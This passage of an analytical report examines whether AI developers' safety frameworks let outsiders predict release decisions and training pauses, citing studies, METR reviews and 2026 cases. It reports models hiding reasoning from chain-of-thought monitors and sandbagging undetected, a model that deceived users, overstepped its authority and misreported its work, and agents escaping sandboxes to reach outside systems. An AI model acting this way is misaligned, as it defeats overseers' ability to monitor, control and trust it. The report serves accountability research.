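Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

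| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

These percentages measure how closely each text matches an ideal, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it keeps a third of its promises. Stelling and colleagues checked whether the text contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company follows it, and they acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. The criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the study's six authors. A developer that rejects his model of risk management could reasonably reject the scores. The scores describe the texts of 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

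### What a clause lets an outsider predict

Most of the policies METR surveyed have a clause on halting development, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. The presence of a halting clause is therefore weak evidence that a company would halt.

Two clauses that METR reproduces show how the strength of a commitment depends on its verb. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" their risks are "sufficiently minimized". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduces its framework as an outline of "thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize".

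Suppose each company announces that a new model has crossed its biological threshold. Under OpenAI's clause, an outsider can expect safeguards before release and could call an immediate release without any safeguards a breach. The outsider can't predict how long the safeguards will take, because OpenAI decides when the risk is low enough. xAI's sentence uses "may", so the company could wait, restrict access or release the model at once without contradicting it. Observers relying on that sentence could not count an immediate release as a broken promise, so they would learn nothing from it about whether xAI keeps promises.

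That comparison is a little unfair to xAI, since the sentence only introduces its framework. METR lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, so other passages may commit it more firmly. METR also notes that xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. An outsider might therefore be able to tell quite precisely when an xAI model has crossed a threshold, but not what the company will do next. For OpenAI, it may be easier to tell what the company will do than when a model has crossed a threshold.

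Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of giving the specifications a forecaster would want. For the risk that people lose control of a model, the frameworks mostly describe open research directions. Testing is underspecified too. Magic's policy gives illustrative capability levels for four threats and commits the company to developing detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models.

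This makes delays hard to forecast. The worked example in the previous section assumed a 0.5 probability that the safeguards would be ready on time. With a list of required safeguards, an outsider could improve on such a guess by checking which ones the company has announced so far.

Several companies measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each releases a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, the most its rule allows. The fifth model is then 61% riskier than the riskiest model at the start (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), although every company has followed its rule. An observer can't predict how much risk the fifth company will allow without first predicting what the other four will release.

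Even companies that measure risk in absolute terms usually don't specify how much risk is acceptable. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining this amount, often because they use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. It is also often unclear who makes the final decision or who could veto it.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Companies' earlier promises offer some evidence on compliance. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues examined all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

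The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence on all 480 pairs of company and indicator. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Scores were lowest by far for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

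A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good security reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights. If all sixteen protected their weights well but only one in six published proof, the average would still be about 17%. Some of the companies also do little model development of their own, so the commitment on weight security hardly applies to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They suggest that future commitments specify what evidence would count as completion and that companies publish a progress report, for example after six months.

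High scores don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. A company may have been testing its models for dangerous abilities anyway, and the study has no comparison that would isolate the commitments' effect. Most of the promises were also easier to keep than a promise to withhold a finished model from customers. By the reasoning of the previous section, OpenAI's 83% should therefore make an observer only slightly more confident about what the company would do at a capability threshold.

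The companies' promise from the Seoul summit to publish their policies is easier to check. In December 2025, about ten months after the deadline, METR counted published policies from only twelve of the twenty signatories, although those that joined late may have had less time.

METR had listed no newer edition of the survey by early November 2026, so this was still its most recent count. Some of the eight may have published a framework since, and a California law now requires large frontier developers to do so. The twelve that had published by December 2025 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so the eight that had not were less well-known developers. But anyone who expected all twenty companies that signed in Seoul to publish a framework would have been wrong about eight of them, even though writing a document is about the least a safety commitment can require of a company.

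### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much the company's models were speeding up its research. This matters for conditional commitments because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development.

The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) quotes METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores and training efficiency records for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on computation, staffing, and how much code people were producing. METR also held about fifteen interviews with key staff. Anthropic kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews and, in a few cases,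 withheld relevant information.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. In informal polls, staff reported working up to twelve times as fast with the latest model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

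In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

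Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have increased the risk METR was studying.

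His second reason is serious, but it leaves outsiders with a conclusion they can't test. METR has worked under lighter redactions before. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. But METR was assessing a different question there, the danger that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions, and the answer may have involved fewer trade secrets.

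During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR studied the pace of capability progress, its causes and what might slow it down. It did not set out to check whether Anthropic had the safeguards its policy would require at that pace, and it left open whether the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold applied. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading of the report and the policy, the company had already crossed that threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Outsiders had METR's measurement but were still waiting for Anthropic to decide whether its own rule had come into force.

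METR came closer to checking Anthropic's statements when it reviewed the company's risk reports, which set out Anthropic's case about the dangers its models pose. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Part of the case rested on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Much of the other evidence was not public. METR had seen some of it in other work but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

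METR reviewed the August risk report by comparing the public version with a private one and with other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An investor or regulator who relied on the public version would have underestimated the level of acceleration, which one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on.

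A few of METR's checks have dealt with safeguards. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for its internal AI agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. Such exercises can show whether a safeguard works, which readers can't learn from the text of a framework.

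All of these checks depended on the companies' cooperation. METR takes no payment for its work, according to KSL, but AI companies have given it free access to their models. A company that expected an embarrassing result could decline to take part, so the favourable findings may come disproportionately from companies with fewer problems.

### The case for discretion

Developers have a reasonable argument against writing everything down in advance. They are setting rules for abilities that no model yet has, using tests that are still crude, and a threshold fixed early may be too high or too low. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework on these grounds, saying they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of frontier AI risk is still developing. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic for this reason.

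METR's findings at Anthropic illustrate the danger of scheduling safety tests purely by the amount of training computation. METR was confident that faster growth in computation had not caused the acceleration, so a company with such a schedule would have kept testing at the old rate while its models improved twice as fast. Anthropic's 2025 rule, which uses a measure of effective compute, would have worked better, but it requires someone at the company to estimate how much the algorithms have improved.

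Vague wording also makes a commitment harder to apply when a decision is due. Many people would hesitate to call an acceleration of 1.3 dramatic, but few would hesitate at 3. Both figures are within METR's range, so Anthropic and its critics could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the threshold applies.

A precise promise can also fail, as Anthropic's promise to define its next safety level shows. In September 2023 the company committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released its first model with ASL-3 protections, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force had high-level capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" promised in 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and pointed to an October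 2024 revision.

Anthropic may have been right to drop the requirement. It had promised to design tests for a level of ability it had not yet seen, and may have learned that this was a poor use of effort. Readers could still compare the 2023 sentence with the 2025 policy and see that the company had not done what it first promised. They could not have made that comparison if Anthropic had written that it "may consider" defining ASL-4.

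Scientific uncertainty is a much weaker excuse for vagueness about who decides than for vagueness about thresholds. The twelve companies fall furthest short of their peers' existing practices in governance, with a median score of 20% against a possible 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, yet the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors. A company can name the person who will decide whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, or set a deadline for publishing that decision, without knowing where the threshold should lie. Either would help a forecaster even if the threshold stayed vague.

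## Release decisions after a model reached a threshold

Outsiders can learn more about a developer's credibility from a single decision at a threshold than from rereading its framework. Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made a handful of release decisions that outsiders can compare with the published frameworks. Where a published threshold clearly applied, the developer ended up releasing the model with extra safeguards. Two of the firmest refusals came in autumn 2026, and both were based on standards that outsiders could not have applied themselves.

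### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's weapons rule requires the ASL-3 safeguards unless the company can show that a model is far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the first use of those safeguards, on Claude Opus 4, to 22 May 2025, eight days after a revised version of the policy took effect.

After testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, and it ruled out the need for anything stronger for Opus 4.

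The company released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards active. Filters called classifiers, trained on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless requests, check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons information. They target long chains of instructions that would help someone through the whole process of making a weapon, and are designed to allow single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. More than 100 security controls protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computing environment. Because the weights are so large, a thief would have to move an unusual amount of data, which gives the security team a chance to notice.

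None of this visibly delayed the launch. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the safeguards for future models when Sonnet 3.7 was still its latest model. Karnofsky had hoped that commitments would encourage such an early start. But starting early also meant that Anthropic never had to choose between following its rule and launching on time. By the reasoning about easy and hard compliance, its compliance should therefore have made observers only slightly more confident in the company.

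Anthropic described its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 as proactive and wrote that its policy allows it to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But if Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, the policy required that standard, and a careful reader of the policy could have predicted the decision.

### OpenAI's "High" models

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires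 them during development.

OpenAI first acted on the High threshold in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In the system card, the document on tests and safeguards that accompanies a release, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the launch as High anyway and activated the safeguards. OpenAI had warned about a month earlier that its models were approaching the threshold.

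OpenAI's decision to treat a model as though it had crossed the threshold, without proof that it had, was stricter than its framework required. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, reviews the test results. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper tests. The framework commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross, but it does not commit OpenAI to treat an unproven model as though it had crossed. A reader who relied on the text alone could have expected OpenAI to decide either way.

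The next decision was easier to foresee. The following month, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and used almost the same words. Outsiders had begun to learn OpenAI's habits, much as investors learned the FOMC's habits without any formal commitment from it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, approved of the practice, and its *Risky Business* lists the classification of ChatGPT agent among the practices that other developers could copy.

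In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Before any model had reached this level, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new one could. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this as the company's first launch at that level. OpenAI applied the label at launch, as it had for ChatGPT agent. It has since faced an allegation that it broke the law over this release.

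A threshold can also change when its owner paraphrases it. The planning post counts a model as High if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, while the framework's examples all involve automation. A model that assists a skilled hacker very well but cannot work alone would probably meet the post's description but might not meet the framework's.

### GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. According to the framework's list of thresholds, OpenAI will then "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also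 said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the threshold for critical cyber capabilities. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

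In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning.

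The evidence in that announcement is impressive, but it does not quite match the threshold's wording. OpenAI describes successes against a browser and an operating system, while the first test refers to flaws of all severity levels in "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have further evidence, or it may have chosen the higher rating out of caution. An outsider with only the published results could have defended a lower rating.

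OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the ordinary version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits (programs that demonstrate a flaw by attacking it). A small group of testers received access for advanced work, and a wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Customers had very little notice. Two days before the release, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the ordinary version was coming soon but declined to give a time frame.

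OpenAI's framework said the company would halt development, but it slowed development and stopped only parts of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that many tasks were still on hold while others had resumed under stricter controls. Ten days later, before announcing the designation, the company restarted the large training run it had held back.

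In OpenAI's defence, the instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and until late August OpenAI had established only that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI could also argue that the stricter controls it set out on 7 August specified the standard that the framework called for. Elsewhere, the framework requires only "additional safeguards" for models that have reached or are likely to reach Critical, and OpenAI met that requirement. But a reader who took "halt" literally would have wrongly forecast a full stop.

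The expected update to the framework is a clearer miss, because OpenAI decided its first Critical case without it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and neither the designation of 1 September nor the safety summary published at release mentions a new version. OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, which in the economists' terms is a Delphic statement, so it broke no promise.

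OpenAI released Astra because it judged the safeguards good enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into harmful hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted tempting targets in a simulated test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The framework requires OpenAI to set a minimum effectiveness for each safeguard, but the announcement gives these results without any minimum, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% passed comfortably or narrowly.

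Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and puts less incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected. OpenAI said the conditions were artificial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that, six days after release, the company added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and clarified how the test with the planted targets related to Astra's training. Anyone who judged the decision on the day of release did so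 without this caveat and clarification.

OpenAI could lower its own safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI said so publicly, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stayed more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this competitor clause in its three posts of August and 1 September. That is mildly encouraging, although nothing in the posts suggests that a rival had made such a release.

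### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the cancellation on Monday 28 September.

In The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why OpenAI didn't release the model. Jain said it had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users accurately what it had done. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that it was more deceptive than the previous model. Citing the Journal, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen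 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* says OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

Only the subject of this bar, alignment, was public beforehand. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI lists "instruction alignment", meaning that a model consistently understands and follows instructions, among the claims it might make to show that a model will not cause severe harm on its own, but warns that its examples are not a definitive checklist. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, without saying how strong. The Astra system card, published on 3 September, introduced a new suite of alignment tests. Its account of internal deployment mentions "blocking alignment evaluations", which a model must pass before wider use inside the company, but gives no pass mark.

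None of these statements gives a score below which OpenAI would refuse to release a model, and Jain cited no published threshold. The threshold was therefore probably internal. An outsider could have predicted that OpenAI would worry about a model that misleads its users, but not how much misleading it would accept.

The reports are consistent with a simple rule that a new model must not be worse than the one already on sale. Outsiders could apply this rule because OpenAI publishes alignment results for its released models. But OpenAI has not publicly adopted it, and the tests keep changing. On 22 September, six days before the cancellation, the company noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests in the Astra system card.

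OpenAI made a real sacrifice, though its size is hard to measure. It cancelled a launch planned for the following month, and did so just before its annual developer conference, on the day Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. But it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it was under pressure to look careful. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee planned a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. A company acting only in its own interest might also have cancelled the launch. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes refuse to release a finished model, but weaker evidence that it will do so because its framework requires it.

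### Anthropic's hold on newer models

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company was postponing pre-training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei acknowledged "costly delays". He presented the six-week training delay as proactive and denied that a particular safety or security risk had prompted it.

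KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* contains no capability threshold, test result or date for resuming general release. Amodei's stated reason for the training delay is to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". A customer waiting for the next Claude model could not use that to predict its release date. Anthropic had also kept updating its top models, Mythos and Fable, in the preceding months, so it is unclear how new a model has to be for the hold to cover it.

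METR had left open whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for accelerated AI research. At the end of November, outsiders had no basis for treating the hold on release as the application of a written rule. The hold will look more like one if Anthropic later finds that the company had crossed the threshold.

### Acting before anyone is sure

Developers applied safeguards to Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 before establishing that the models needed them. OpenAI also tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. In practice, developers add or tighten safeguards when they can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

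If a developer applies safeguards whenever testing cannot rule out a dangerous ability, forecasters have to consider the quality of the tests as well as the model's ability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next model has the ability, and testing can clear only half of the models that lack it. The developer will then apply the safeguards with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. A forecaster who considered only the model's ability would estimate 30%. Better tests would make safeguards less common because they would clear more of the models that lack the ability.

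The rule of thumb holds best when acting early causes little delay. The safeguards for Opus 4 were ready, and the other High designations accompanied releases that went ahead. Acting early on Astra meant real delays, and OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. It applied the formal label, which carried stricter consequences, only once it had more evidence.

A precautionary label also lets a developer leave open whether a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. OpenAI's phrase "treat as High" commits it to the safeguards without settling the model's true ability. People who write forecasting questions should therefore ask which safeguards a developer will apply, because a question about whether the model crossed the threshold may never be resolved.

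### Between release and refusal

When a model has reached a threshold, developers have mostly released it with restrictions. Some block certain abilities for all users, as Anthropic did with weapons information in Opus 4. Others give access only to certain customers. OpenAI did both for Astra, releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking tasks and giving testers broader access.

Readers of the frameworks had reason to expect this. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend "alternative deployment conditions" when safeguards fall short, and aims to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible. The framework also mentions "trust-based access", in which the safety argument depends on who the users are. The middle option is also commercially attractive, because the developer keeps most of its revenue and can still say that it held something back.

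Two other launches in 2026 fell between the extremes. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, and Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model at the end of September. Both launches are weaker evidence about threshold rules than Astra is, because a company may limit access for reasons other than a safety rule, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to serve its largest customers first.

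A restricted release makes forecasts harder to score. Suppose two people had each put a 90% chance on OpenAI "releasing Astra" by the end of September. One meant the version that most customers can buy, and scores 0.01 on the Brier scale. The other, a security researcher, meant the model with its full hacking ability, and scores 0.81 if only testers had that by then, as OpenAI planned.

Some of Astra's safeguards monitor the model itself for misbehaviour, rather than filtering questions about dangerous subjects. OpenAI warned that these safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops. For example, an accounting firm that leaves Astra to reconcile its books overnight could find the job unfinished in the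 morning because of safeguards tied to a hacking threshold.

### Standards that outsiders could not apply

The release decisions for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra each involved a threshold that the developer had published well in advance, and the developer released the model each time. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic put its newer models on hold, but neither cited a published threshold. So far, published thresholds have been more useful for predicting which safeguards will accompany a release than for predicting a refusal to release.

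Developers may be stricter than their published frameworks because they keep finding problems that nobody foresaw when the frameworks were written. OpenAI's 2025 framework concentrates on weapons, hacking and runaway AI research. It has no numerical threshold for a model that conceals what it has done from its user, but few people would want OpenAI to release such a model merely for that reason. A less generous explanation is that developers write their thresholds so that they can nearly always meet them and still release. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, a forecaster who looks only at the framework will miss some of the most important reasons for delay.

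Even when developers had published thresholds, release depended partly on their own judgement of whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra's release on 3 September, rather than later, depended on that judgement, and OpenAI published no figure that outsiders could have used to judge the safeguards themselves.

### The decisions nobody announced

These cases are the ones that became public. A developer that drops a disappointing or dangerous model before naming it does not have to tell anyone. Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public through a newspaper, although OpenAI then confirmed and explained it. If developers often hold models back without announcing it, they are more cautious than these cases suggest.

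A count of announced threshold designations cannot show how often developers apply their rules when they should, because it omits models released without one. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model stays below preset scores on automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it needs no further action. Smaller updates usually fall outside the framework unless they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. A model that should have triggered a threshold but narrowly missed the preset scores would look like any other release to outsiders.

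In each documented case, the developer interpreted the tests and made the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. OpenAI promises outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and such testing is available. A developer could also rate a model's risk too high, since a Critical rating advertises the model's skill, and a developer that expects to release the model anyway may not mind giving it one.

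| Case | Threshold and test result | Decision | Time | Departure from the published text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CBRN-3; need for ASL-3 undetermined | Release with ASL-3 safeguards | No visible delay | None visible |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology; no definitive evidence | Release with High safeguards | About a month after a general warning | Stricter than the text |
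| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity; treated as High | Release | Label came with the launch | Disputed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | – | No general release | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity; first "cannot rule out", then confirmed | Release without advanced hacking help; more access for testers | 25 days to designation, 27 to release | Partial pause where the text says "halt"; no sign of the expected update |
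| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No threshold cited; overstepped its authority and misreported its work | Cancelled | Shortly before an October launch | Pass mark apparently unpublished |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | – | Restricted initial access | – | – |
| Anthropic's newer models, November 2026 | No threshold or test result cited | General release on hold | No end date reported | No published condition cited |

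## Training runs paused or postponed

Customers notice when a developer withholds a model they were waiting for, but a pause in training changes very little outside the company because existing products stay on sale and the chips can do other work. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or postponed training in the second half of 2026, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the two companies. OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic's in the summer, followed incidents in which AI agents in training or testing bypassed their restrictions and reached other organisations' systems.

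### OpenAI's August pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them in search of weaknesses and extend its monitoring.

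OpenAI paused frontier RL training for two reasons, a security breach in July and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Only the evidence about Astra matches a published condition. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development for Critical models. A breach is not a capability threshold, so readers of the framework had little reason to expect it to stop training. OpenAI presented the changes as part of a wider tightening of its standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

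Nothing OpenAI had published would have let outsiders forecast when its largest run would restart. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first, but did not say how much. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Measuring the electricity its data centres used would not have helped outsiders much either, since the smaller runs continued throughout. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to its *Path to Astra*.

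OpenAI also adopted a much more precise rule for individual training runs. It aims to have automated monitors raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Help Net Security, it adds about 20% to the computation that OpenAI monitors. Unlike most clauses in the safety frameworks, the rule specifies a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. But only OpenAI sees the alerts, so the rule may help its staff predict what their colleagues will do without helping anyone outside the company.

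### The September pause

In late September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools, after finding a gap in the network restrictions on one training run. This time it announced the conditions for ending the pause. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had to confirm it had closed the gap and carry out more staged attacks on the system. It would not resume training the model involved at all.

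This was the clearest end condition in any of the 2026 pauses, though for the staged attacks it required only that OpenAI carry them out, whatever the results. In those attacks, teams of AI agents escaped their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. By its own account, OpenAI met the condition it had set.

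Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day of the original fault. OpenAI first stopped the affected run and decided on the wider pause afterwards, so the wider pause may have been slightly shorter than 11 days.

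The public learned of the restart on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). For the 22 days before that, anyone relying on OpenAI's last announcement would have thought that training was probably still on hold. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance on 15 October that it was still on hold would have had a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a guess of 50%. The forecaster mainly lacked a notice that the pause had ended, though better reasoning about OpenAI's incentives might have helped a little.

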